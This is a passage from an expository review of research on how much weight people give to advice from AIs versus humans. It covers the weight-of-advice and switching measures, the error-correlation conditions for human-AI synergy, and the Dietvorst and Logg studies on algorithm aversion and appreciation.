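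The average is more useful for describing how a typical person treats a typical recommendation, while the regression comes closer to describing how advice changes the forecasts that started furthest from it. Neither ranking of the advisers is reliable here, because the regression intervals overlap widely and none of the differences between the averages is statistically significant. Each adviser also appeared on different tasks and in a fixed order, so a difference could come from the tasks.

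Unlike a single ratio, regression can also divide the movement from the initial forecast among several advisers, as long as the gaps between that forecast and each recommendation vary separately from round to round. When participants saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the initial forecast.

In some later rounds, the researchers set the enterprise AI's recommendation as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the other side. For example, if the true outcome was 450 and the personal AI's recommendation was 500, the enterprise AI's was 400, so the average of the two was exactly right. Participants' forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average, because they also used their own forecasts and did not weigh the two recommendations equally. With unadjusted advice they were off by 30.3, but the difference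 is too uncertain to establish that the adjustment helped.

The researchers also checked how well the earlier weights predicted these rounds. The weights implied an average error of 22.2, fairly close to the actual 24.9, but the individual forecasts they predicted differed from participants' answers by 30.2 on average. A fitted weight can therefore describe a group's accuracy quite well and still predict individuals' answers poorly.

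Weights also leave out advice that people never see. In ten rounds of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to reveal the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 20% of rounds with a ten-character code and the shortest time limit, where more than half of the attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice, while three obtained it every time. Conditions got harder in a fixed order, so fatigue may explain part of the decline. If people consult an AI half the time and give it a weight of 0.4 when they do, its average influence is about 0.2, but researchers who always display the advice will measure 0.4.

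### Typical weights

Most of the published evidence uses the ratio. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 average weights from 129 separate samples, with 17,296 participants. The overall average was 39% (95% interval 37% to 42%), higher than the roughly 30% they quote from earlier research as typical.

The adviser's description made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one. Neutral advisers were often described as "another participant", while high-quality ones included experts and the average of many people's estimates. The difference between low and neutral was small and only just significant in the combined analysis (p = 0.037), and Bailey and colleagues treat the two groups as not differing when they discuss the results.

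The 50% benchmark is meant for estimates of similar quality, so a weight of 48% may still be too low for an adviser who is much better than the person advised, and 32% may be too high for one who is much worse. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people respond to the described quality of advice and not to its actual accuracy. The evidence that people don't respond to actual accuracy is thin, because Bailey and colleagues could code it for only 35% of the weights and left it out of the combined analysis.

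Reliance also varied with the type of question. When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as stock forecasts. Sales forecasts may therefore produce higher weights than jar counting, whoever gives the advice. Age, gender and national culture did not predict the weight, although few participants were children or older adults.

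The 39% is an average of very different results. Less than 1% of the variation in weights came from chance differences between samples, about 57% from differences between conditions within the same study, and about 43% from differences between studies. Some studies with low weights also seem to have gone unpublished. A statistical correction for this lowered the figure for high-quality advisers from 48% to 41% and the figures for the other two groups by three points or less, but the tests for missing studies within each group were not significant.

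These results limit what comparisons between AI and human advisers can show. If an experimenter describes the AI as highly accurate and the person as "another participant", the descriptions alone might produce a difference of around ten points.

### Distance, agreement and switching

Without an initial estimate, researchers can still measure the distance between the final estimate and the advice, which is 500 − 380 = 120 beans in the jar trial. This measure involves no division, so it never becomes unstable. But it is in the units of the task, and it cannot distinguish people who moved toward the AI's advice from people who agreed with it from the start.

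Two measures from yes-or-no tasks are also common. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, also called the switching rate, as the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the AI's answer. The agreement fraction counts people who already had the same answer as if they had relied on the AI, while the switch fraction leaves those cases out. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed, often both in the same study.

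A switching rate for estimates needs a cut-off, because few people copy the AI's number exactly. The jar participant with a weight of 0.4 switched if the cut-off is a third of the way to the AI's estimate, but not if it is half. The share of answers counted as "reliant" in the same experiment therefore depends on which cut-off the researcher picks. Reporting the whole distribution of weights avoids this problem.

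### Following the right advice

A high weight or switching rate is desirable only when the advice is good. For yes-or-no tasks, researchers check this with two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. "Relative AI reliance" is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

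Suppose that people answer 100 questions about whether a jar holds more than 400 beans, with these results:

| First answer | AI's answer | Trials | Final answer matches AI | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 75 |

The agreement fraction is 81%. The participants switched in 21 of the 40 disagreements, so the switching rate is 52.5%. They followed 18 of 30 pieces of helpful advice, or 60%, and resisted 7 of 10 pieces of harmful advice, or 70%.

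An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the participant was wrong before seeing it. By that standard, people in the same trials over-relied in 13 of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 65%. Of those 20 cases, the participant was right to begin with in 10, and the AI misled them in 3 of these, or 30%. Raees and Papangelis assign ten of their 22 studies to each approach, so two papers that report "overreliance" may not have measured the same thing.

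The ratios can also favour less accurate people. The participants in the table were right 75 times out of 100. Someone who always copied the AI would be right 80 times, but would follow 100% of the helpful advice and resist none of the harmful advice. Their two ratios would average 50%, compared with 65% for the participants. The participants were in a sense more discerning, but the AI was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so they lost more correct answers by ignoring helpful advice than they gained by resisting harmful advice. Researchers therefore need to report how often each kind of disagreement occurred as well as the ratios.

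Researchers can sort trials by whether the person's initial estimate or the AI's was closer to the truth, then compare the average weight of advice in the two groups. People who use advice well should give it more weight when the AI is closer. But this comparison doesn't account for trials in which the truth lies between the two estimates, where moving partway toward the AI's estimate can give a more accurate answer than either.

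A more exact method calculates the weight that would have led to the true answer. For the jar with 450 beans, that weight is (450 − 300) / (500 − 300) = 0.75, so the participant's 0.4 was too low. If the AI had said 630, the ideal weight would have been 150 / 330, or about 0.45, and 0.4 would have been close to ideal. If the AI had said 180, the ideal weight would have been −1.25, meaning that the participant should have moved away from the advice.

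These values vary too much to judge from a single trial whether someone uses advice well. Over many items, a researcher can calculate the one weight that would have made the final estimates most accurate and compare it with the weight people used. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* fits a formula that describes only what people did, so it cannot replace this calculation. Greiner and colleagues came closer with their formula for the true apartment prices in Vienna. The participant's own estimate added so little to that formula that most participants would probably have done well with a weight on the advice close to 1.

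## When can a combined estimate beat both the human and the AI?

Whether combining a person's estimate with an AI's can achieve synergy depends mainly on how large each one's errors are and on the error correlation, which is how far the two err in the same direction on the same items. Economists worked out the arithmetic for pairs of forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 looked for the weights that minimize the error of a combined forecast.

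### The error of a weighted average

Suppose that neither the person nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low overall. On a given jar the person misses by e_h beans and the AI by e_a, where a positive number means too many. A final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w then misses by (1 − w)·e_h + w·e_a. Squaring this and averaging over many jars gives

error variance = (1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

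Here s_h and s_a are the standard deviations of the person's and the AI's errors, roughly the size of a typical miss, and r is the correlation between those errors, from −1 to 1. When r is positive, the person and the AI tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the last term adds to the error. Their mistakes partly cancel if r is negative.

As w rises from 0, the variance traces a U. Its lowest point is at

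best weight on the AI = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2·r·s_h·s_a)

If the errors are independent (r = 0), the optimal weight on the advice reduces to s_h² / (s_h² + s_a²), which is the formula Bednarik and Schultze derive. An adviser whose error variance is a third of the judge's should then get a weight of 75%.

The table applies the formula to two human-AI pairs with r = 0.3. In one, the person typically misses by 40 beans and the AI by 20. In the other, both typically miss by 30.

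| Weight on the AI | Typical error, person 40 and AI 20 | Typical error, both 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 40 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 27.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.5 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| 0.8 | 19.9 | 26.4 |
| 0.89 | 19.6 | 27.9 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 20 | 30 |

For the unequal pair, the best weight is 0.89, which gives an error of 19.6, barely below the AI's 20. Someone who moves 40% of the way to the advice, about the average that Bailey and colleagues found, ends up with an error of 27.5. That is well below the human's 40, so the advice produces augmentation, but the AI alone would have done much better. For the equal pair, a weight of 0.5 is best, 0.4 is almost as good, and any weight between 0 and 1 produces synergy.

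When the AI is the better estimator, synergy is possible only if the best weight is below 1, and the formula gives such a weight only if

r < s_a / s_h

For the unequal pair, the limit on r is 0.5. On jars where the AI guesses 10 beans too many, a person with r at 0.3 guesses 6 too many on average, so a small step from the AI's estimate towards the person's brings it closer to the truth. With r at 0.6, the person guesses 12 too many on average, and the same step makes the estimate worse. The formula then gives a best weight of 1.08 on the AI's estimate, which means going past that estimate, away from one's own. People could do this deliberately only if they knew that they share the AI's mistakes and exaggerate them. The apartment prices in Vienna seem to lie near the limit, since the participants' own estimates added almost nothing once the algorithm's estimate was known. If the person is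 the better estimator, the condition is the same with s_h and s_a swapped.

Even when the condition is met, the participant must use a suitable weight. The U is symmetrical around its lowest point, so the unequal pair achieves synergy only at weights between 0.79 and 1. If r is 0.3, a habitual weight of 0.4 achieves synergy only when the person's typical error is between roughly 0.6 and 1.3 times the AI's. A person who is twice as inaccurate as the AI and moves only 40% of the way toward its estimate can achieve synergy only if the two parties' errors are strongly negatively correlated.

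### Estimates on opposite sides of the truth

Averaging is the simplest way to see where the gain comes from. If a jar holds 450 beans and the two estimates are 300 and 350, their average of 325 misses by 125, the mean of their separate misses of 150 and 100. If the estimates are 300 and 630, as in an earlier example, they fall on opposite sides of the truth, and their average of 465 misses by 15. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this "bracketing". When the estimates bracket the truth, the average misses by less than the mean of the two separate misses; otherwise it misses by exactly that mean. Over many items, averaging therefore cannot do worse than picking one of the two at random. People in Larrick and Soll's experiments commonly misunderstood this, though less so when they saw the estimates bracket the truth more often.

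A compromise between the human's and the AI's estimates can beat both only if one is too high and the other too low. Even then, the plain average beats both only when the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the true value is 450 and the estimates are 300 and 460, for instance, the average of 380 misses by 70, while the estimate of 460 misses by 10.

Two estimates bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low, and this happens less often the more their errors are correlated. For unbiased errors that follow a bell curve, it happens half the time when the correlation (r) is 0, about 40% of the time when r is 0.3, and 9% when r is 0.96. Wang and colleagues say that bracketing is rare in practice because forecasts usually draw on overlapping information and similar methods. They are writing about statistical models, but the same may be true of a person and an AI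 looking at the same photograph of a jar.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between the errors of human forecasters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from prediction markets and time series. The human forecasters had not seen the models' answers.

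The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how much people and language models think alike. When a person forecasts a 60% chance of an event and a model forecasts 70%, both forecasts are too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, even if they rest on entirely different evidence. Similarly, a heatwave that nobody foresaw makes every forecast of ice cream sales too low. Such shared surprises raise r, but they also bring s_h and s_a closer together, which relaxes the limit on r.

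Soll and Larrick (2009) compared averaging two estimates with choosing one of them. According to Bednarik and Schultze, Soll and Larrick's model uses the difference in accuracy between judge and adviser, the chance that the judge recognizes who is better, and how much the information behind the two estimates overlaps. Choosing beats averaging only if the difference in accuracy is large and easy to spot, and the advantage of choosing grows if judge and adviser share a bias.

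Bednarik and Schultze model a judge who weights the two estimates by perceived accuracy, and find that the judge can do well even when those perceptions are quite wrong. Suppose the errors are independent and the judge's typical error is 50% larger than the adviser's. Perfect weighting leaves 31% of the judge's own error variance, and plain averaging leaves 36%. A judge who misjudges the ratio of the two variances by 50% in either direction still ends up at 32% or 33%. Choosing the estimate that seems more accurate beats weighting only when the adviser is far better and the judge notices this but severely underestimates the gap. A person who knows that the AI is better but gives its estimate a weight of 0.4 is in that position.

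### What the AI adds to what the person knows

The variance formula takes the correlation between the errors as given. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model where it comes from in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the world contains many small, independent clues about the quantity, and the person and the AI each average the clues they have. Their errors are correlated because they share some clues. Amin and colleagues define the overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In the notation above, the overlap equals r·s_a / s_h, so it is 0.15 for the unequal pair and 0.3 for the equal one.

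Their central result splits the effect of advice into two parts:

gain over the human alone = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The value is the gain from combining the estimates with the best weight. For the unequal pair, the best weight lowers the average squared error from 1,600 to 383, a gain of 1,217. The penalty for using another weight is the squared distance between that weight and the best one, multiplied by the average squared gap between the two estimates, so a wrong weight reduces the gain most when the person and the AI often disagree widely. At a weight of 0.4, the penalty for the unequal pair is 372, which leaves an actual gain of 845. For the equal pair, the value is 315 and the penalty at 0.4 is 13.

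In this model, advice can harm only people who misuse it. Amin and colleagues study one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own evidence. For example, if the person and the AI both rely on the height of the jar, the person counts that clue twice and takes the AI's agreement as confirmation.

For the unequal pair, a person who knows both error sizes but ignores the correlation would give the AI a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.89, which raises the error from 19.6 to 19.9. This is a much smaller mistake than moving only 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate, as people do. Ignoring the correlation does more damage when the person is the better estimator. If the person typically misses by 20 and the AI by 40, with r at 0.4, the best weight on the AI is 0.06. Someone who assumes independence would use 0.2 and have an error of 20.6,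 which is worse than the 20 they would have without advice.

The full model also gives the person and the AI a shared prior expectation, such as how many beans jars usually hold. A person with correlation neglect also moves too far from that expectation. Amin and colleagues illustrate the model with a prior that is as informative as the person's own clues. The table restates their thresholds in terms of the AI's typical error relative to the person's.

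| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with advice does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | AI's error above 0.80 times the person's | Below 0.80 times |
| 0.67 | AI's error above 1.21 times the person's | Between 0.95 and 1.21 times | Below 0.95 times |
| 0.85 | AI's error above the person's | Never | Below the person's |

When the person already knows fewer than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI improves their estimates. When the overlap is larger, a weak AI makes their estimates worse, and above a certain overlap (0.75 in this illustration) the combined estimate cannot beat both the person and the AI, however accurate the AI is.

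Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves, as long as people keep misusing it in the same way. Their set-up doesn't support a claim this strong. The AI can only collect clues from a pool it has access to, and it stops improving once it has used them all. If the person knows enough that lies outside the pool, the AI may never reach the point where it does best alone. The paper is also purely theoretical and leaves measuring overlap in real tasks to future work.

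The model makes two further assumptions that favour the combination. First, it assumes that both parties average their clues correctly. When the AI is better, this keeps r from exceeding s_a / s_h, so a perfect user would always gain something from the person's estimate unless the AI has every clue the person has. Real people may overreact to a clue that misleads the AI only slightly, which can push r above this limit. Second, the model assumes that the person knows how accurate the AI is, which a new user of a new model does not.

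Byun and Wilder drop this last assumption. In their model, a person knows how their own estimates relate to the truth and to the AI's estimates, but has only a lower limit on how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can always find a rule guaranteed to beat working alone. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person, in proportion to the correlation. This guarantees augmentation but not synergy. Byun and Wilder also tried to change the correlation by rewording the instructions to the language model. Asking for contrarian reasoning lowered it from 0.963 to 0.498 on ForecastBench and from 0.216 to −0.338 on the survey experiments, the only case where it became negative. The model's own errors on the survey experiments grew, and the combined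 forecasts improved only slightly.

### Departing from the AI in the right direction

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, reaches the same condition geometrically, without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. The AI's estimates for a whole set of jars are represented as one point, the person's as another and the true counts as a third. The squared distance between a set of estimates and the truth is then the total squared error. If someone gives the AI's advice the same weight on every jar, their final estimates lie on the straight line between the AI's point and the person's. The best weight gives the point on that line closest to the truth.

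For a weighted average of the person's and the AI's estimates to beat both, the person's departures from the AI must meet two requirements. First, they must tend to correct the AI's errors, so that the person's estimates tend to be lower than the AI's where the AI's are too high. Second, they must be large enough. If the person corrects the AI too little, mixing in the AI's estimates shrinks the correction further, so the person's own estimates are better than any mixture. For unbiased errors, the first requirement is r < s_a / s_h and the second is r < s_h / s_a, where r is the correlation between the person's and the AI's errors, and s_h and s_a are the standard deviations of those errors. An AI that is more accurate than the person therefore always satisfies the second requirement.

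The more directly the person's departures oppose the AI's errors, the more of those errors the best weight can remove. The best weight removes 35% of the AI's squared error in the equal pair but only 4% in the unequal pair, where the departures are nearly unrelated to the AI's errors. Ferrario illustrates this using a model trained on California house prices. He invents "human" estimates and places them at chosen angles and distances from the model's. This confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about the angles real people achieve.

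Ferrario judges success by a stricter standard than synergy. He compares the final estimate on each item with whichever of the two estimates was closer on that item, whereas synergy compares averages over all items. For the equal pair with bell-curve errors, someone who always picked the closer estimate would have a typical error of 18.8, compared with 24.2 for averaging. Plain averaging of two equally good estimates meets Ferrario's standard only when r is below about −0.24. He suggests the standard for medicine and other settings where individual errors matter, but it is hard to meet because nobody knows in advance which estimate is closer. A person who either keeps their own estimate or copies the AI's on every item can at best match the standard, while a person who compromises can exceed it.

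### Where real estimates break the assumptions

The variance formula and the model of Amin and colleagues assume unbiased errors. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and point out that averaging reduces the random error. Averaging does not reduce a bias that both estimates share, so the average of two estimates that are both 20 beans too low is also 20 too low. If both members of the equal pair had that bias on top of their random errors, each would typically miss by 36.1 beans, and their average would miss by 31.4. If one tended to be 20 too low and the other 20 too high, the biases would cancel and the average would miss by 24.2.

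When the AI is much more accurate than the person, combining their estimates helps only a little, and that gain can disappear if only the person is biased. If the person in the unequal pair also guesses 50 beans too low on average, giving the AI a weight of 0.89 produces an error of 20.3, which is worse than the AI alone. The best weight is then 0.96, for an error of 19.8. Correcting the bias may help more than adding an adviser. In the survey experiments, adjusting the human forecasts to fit the true results as well as possible halved their average squared error, from 0.0104 to 0.0052, and adding the language model's forecasts lowered it only to 0.0051. This adjustment required the true results, which a participant does not have. Where past results exist, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes combining the forecasts and then using past errors to correct the result, which involves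 less guesswork than correcting each forecast separately.

Estimation errors are often skewed as well, because nobody can guess fewer than zero beans but some people guess thousands. A few very large misses may explain why errors varied so much among the students without advice in the experiment by Schultze and colleagues. Because the formula works with squared errors, such misses have a large effect on the weight it recommends. Wang and colleagues report that the best weights depend strongly on skew and on whether errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, as when a shop loses more by running out of stock than by ordering too much. Averaging on a ratio scale sometimes works better for skewed guesses. If a jar holds 450 beans and the estimates are 150 and 1,350, a third and three times the true number, their ordinary average is 750, but the square root of their product is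 450.

Using one weight throughout also assumes that neither party's accuracy varies from item to item. Suppose the errors are independent, and the person typically misses by 20 and the AI by 40 on half of the jars, with the reverse on the other half. Both have an overall error of 31.6. Giving the AI a fixed weight of 0.5 lowers the error to 22.4, but giving it 0.2 on the jars the person is good at and 0.8 on the others lowers it to 17.9. People who know which jars are which can therefore beat the best fixed weight. Varying the weight for no good reason raises the error. For the unequal pair, ignoring the advice half the time and giving it a weight of 0.8 otherwise gives an error of 31.6, against 27.5 for a steady 0.4.

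When the estimates are probabilities, as in the earlier rain forecast, the best answer can lie outside the range between them. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags, but a doctor who averaged the two estimates would still get 6.5%. Ferrario proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, no rule that keeps the final probability between the two inputs can beat whichever input is closer to the outcome in each case. Rules that move the probability outside that range can.

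The formula needs s_h, s_a and r, which people can only guess from experience. Forecasters have found that a plain average often does better than weights calculated from past data, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports an explanation by Smith and Wallis: estimating the weights adds errors, so a plain average can do better when the best weights are close to equal. A plain average therefore works well for the equal pair, but not when the AI is far more accurate than the person. For the unequal pair, equal weights give an error of 24.9 beans, while copying the AI gives 20, only 0.4 more than the best weight would give.

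## Do people give more weight to advice from an AI or from a person?

People should give equally good advice the same weight whether it comes from a computer or a person, but in experiments they often don't. Two well-known papers seem to disagree about which adviser people favour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people avoid an algorithm in favour of human judgement even where the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people give more weight to the same advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

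### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's eventual percentile rank among their classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a statistical model they had built from the same kinds of facts.

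The researchers randomly assigned the 361 participants in the first study to four groups:

- One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true percentile after each.
- One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true percentiles.
- One group made forecasts and also saw the model's.
- One group had no practice.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true value, and no one could use their own forecasts for some applicants and the model's for others.

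The model was more accurate in every study. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In the bigger airline study, with 1,036 participants, people missed by 8.3 ranks on their paid forecasts and the model by 4.3. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster during practice, although for them the difference was not statistically significant in one study.

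Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people without practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts differed less, averaging 2.70 among those without practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, and this difference was not significant. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

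Some disappointment with the admissions model was reasonable. Its estimates were off by about 23 percentiles in practice, only slightly better than the 25 or so expected from always answering 50 if the applicants were spread evenly. But the participants were off by nearly 27, so the model was still the better choice. Disappointment is harder to justify in the airline task, where the model made about half as much error as people did.

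The last study tested whether participants simply preferred their own forecasts. In it, 354 new people chose between the model and an anonymous participant from the first study, whose practice results they saw. As before, seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it.

### The same number with a different label

In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues used the judge-advisor design and measured the weight of advice instead of asking people to pick a forecaster. The advice was the average of many earlier participants' estimates. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully describe the same number as coming from an algorithm or from other people.

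| Task | Participants | Human source named | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight from a photo | 202 | Participants in an earlier experiment | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Body weight from the same photo | 102 | Another participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

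Labelling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight people gave it by 12 to 16 percentage points. This helped participants in the photo task, because the advice was 163 pounds and the person in the photo weighed 164. Someone who moves 45% of the way to nearly perfect advice keeps about 55% of their initial error, compared with about 70% for someone who moves 30%. When 119 researchers predicted the outcome of the dating experiment, they expected the opposite result, with human advice getting 14 points more weight than the algorithm's. Many of them had been recruited through a mailing list on judgement and decision making.

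The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but left out the practice round, so the 403 participants saw no results from any forecaster. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% based their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

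The preference for algorithmic advice was also weaker among professionals. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photo and the probabilities of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western country imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the human advice. The professionals discounted both heavily, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. When it was labeled as coming from people, the two groups were about equally accurate.

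That loss of accuracy was measured on three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It put the probability of sanctions at 12%, but sanctions came two days before the deadline. A professional who ignored the advice could easily have done better on that question. The groups also differed in much more than forecasting experience, as Logg and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is better evidence that these professionals resisted advice than that their resistance generally makes forecasts worse.

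Even people who favour an algorithm may use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. The ideal weight is about 50% for one random person but close to 100% for the average of 314 people, because one's own estimate is just one more among hundreds. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 24%, about 26 points too low, and the algorithm's 34%, about 66 points too low.

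### How both results can hold

Dietvorst and colleagues measured algorithm aversion by which forecaster people chose, whereas algorithm appreciation is measured by how far people move their estimates towards the advice. Suppose a participant gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45 and a stranger's a weight of 0.30. This is algorithm appreciation, but in both cases the final estimate is closer to the participant's initial estimate than to the advice. If the same participant had to choose between their own estimate and the algorithm's, they might well keep their own and appear to avoid the algorithm.

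The difference between choosing and weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because Logg and colleagues also found a preference for the algorithm when people had to choose. Timing matters more. Logg and colleagues' participants decided before seeing how accurate the algorithm was, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the model's errors. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen these errors either preferred the model or were indifferent, so the two papers largely agree about decisions made at that stage.

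Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose estimate is the alternative. 88% chose the algorithm over a stranger's estimate, compared with 66% over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues saw the same tendency when they compared their first and last studies, though they warn against reading much into comparisons across experiments. People's preference for their own judgement makes them less likely to choose an algorithm, but it doesn't explain why seeing the model make errors also put people off it when the alternative was a stranger's estimate.

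Neither paper varied the response format, the timing and what the AI was compared with in a single experiment, so their results don't show how much each contributes. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, which is about advice from systems that combine people and algorithms, cites two papers that suggest other explanations, judging by their titles. Logg and Schlund (2024) attribute the conflicting results to the difference between hypothetical and real judgements. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) report that a preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict whether or how people use it. If the second finding holds, asking people which adviser they prefer reveals little about how much weight they give its advice.

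Some of the disagreement is also about what "algorithm aversion" means. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected definitions from more than twenty papers. Some researchers use the term only when people reject an algorithm that they can see is better, others use it for any dislike of algorithms, and one group uses it for discounting a computer's advice more than identical human advice. Only this last definition is the direct opposite of what Logg and colleagues measured.

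### Harder questions and bad advice

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked whether the preference for algorithms grows as questions get harder. In three experiments with 1,500 participants, people estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd. They then saw advice attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. No algorithm was used, and in the first two experiments the advice was always the true count, whatever the label.

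In the first experiment, each participant saw only one kind of label, and the algorithm label raised the weight participants gave to advice by about 11 percentage points. In the second, each of the 514 participants saw both labels, and the difference was about 7 points. On easy photographs, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In all three experiments, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by 3.5 to 3.8 points more on hard photographs than on easy ones.

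Bogert and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithmic advice grows with difficulty, and they call this effect robust and practically significant. It is consistent but small compared with how much difficulty increases reliance on advice from any source. In the first experiment, people gave any advice about 15 points more weight on hard photographs. People who are unsure of a count mainly rely more on advice of any kind, and slightly more still if they think it comes from an algorithm.

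Other evidence on difficulty is mixed. Logg and colleagues found no relationship between how hard participants thought the photo task was and how much weight they gave the advice. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. With the easier target, people were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, which is consistent with Bogert and colleagues' findings.

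The third crowd experiment also tested poor advice. On half of the photographs, the advice was twice the true count. People gave bad advice from the crowd about 11 points less weight than good advice from the crowd. For the algorithm, the difference was more than 14 points. This resembles the quick loss of confidence in the 2015 studies, but on a much smaller scale. Based on the fitted model, participants still seem to have given the algorithm's bad advice slightly more weight than the crowd's. They could rely on the algorithm less without abandoning it because the task let them weight the advice instead of making an all-or-nothing choice.

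### Advice from language models

The word "algorithm" meant almost nothing to participants in these studies, but many people have now used a chatbot and have some idea of what it can do. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, advice from text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and told them it came from either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". Some also saw a written justification.

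Students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, which is not numerical estimation in the usual sense. They spread 100% of their confidence over four options, both before and after seeing the advice. Zhang measured how far they moved towards full confidence in the recommended option. A student who raised their confidence in that option from 25% to 55% covered 30 of the remaining 75 points, so the weight on the advice was 0.4.

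The label made no significant difference. Among students who saw no justification, advice from the "expert" got 2.7 points less weight than advice from the "AI chatbot", with a standard error of 5.9 points. The true difference could therefore be zero or as large as some that Logg and colleagues found. Zhang calculates that detecting a difference of the observed size would take a sample about four times larger. He also notes that "expert" was a vague description.

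The evidence that students used the advice poorly is stronger. They gave it an average weight of 0.367, but a weight of 0.61 would have produced the most accurate probabilities. Zhang scored the answers with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better.

| How students used the advice | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 25% on every option, for comparison | 0.750 |
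| As they actually did | 0.673 |
| A weight of 0.367 on every question | 0.588 |
| A weight of 0.61 on every question | 0.556 |

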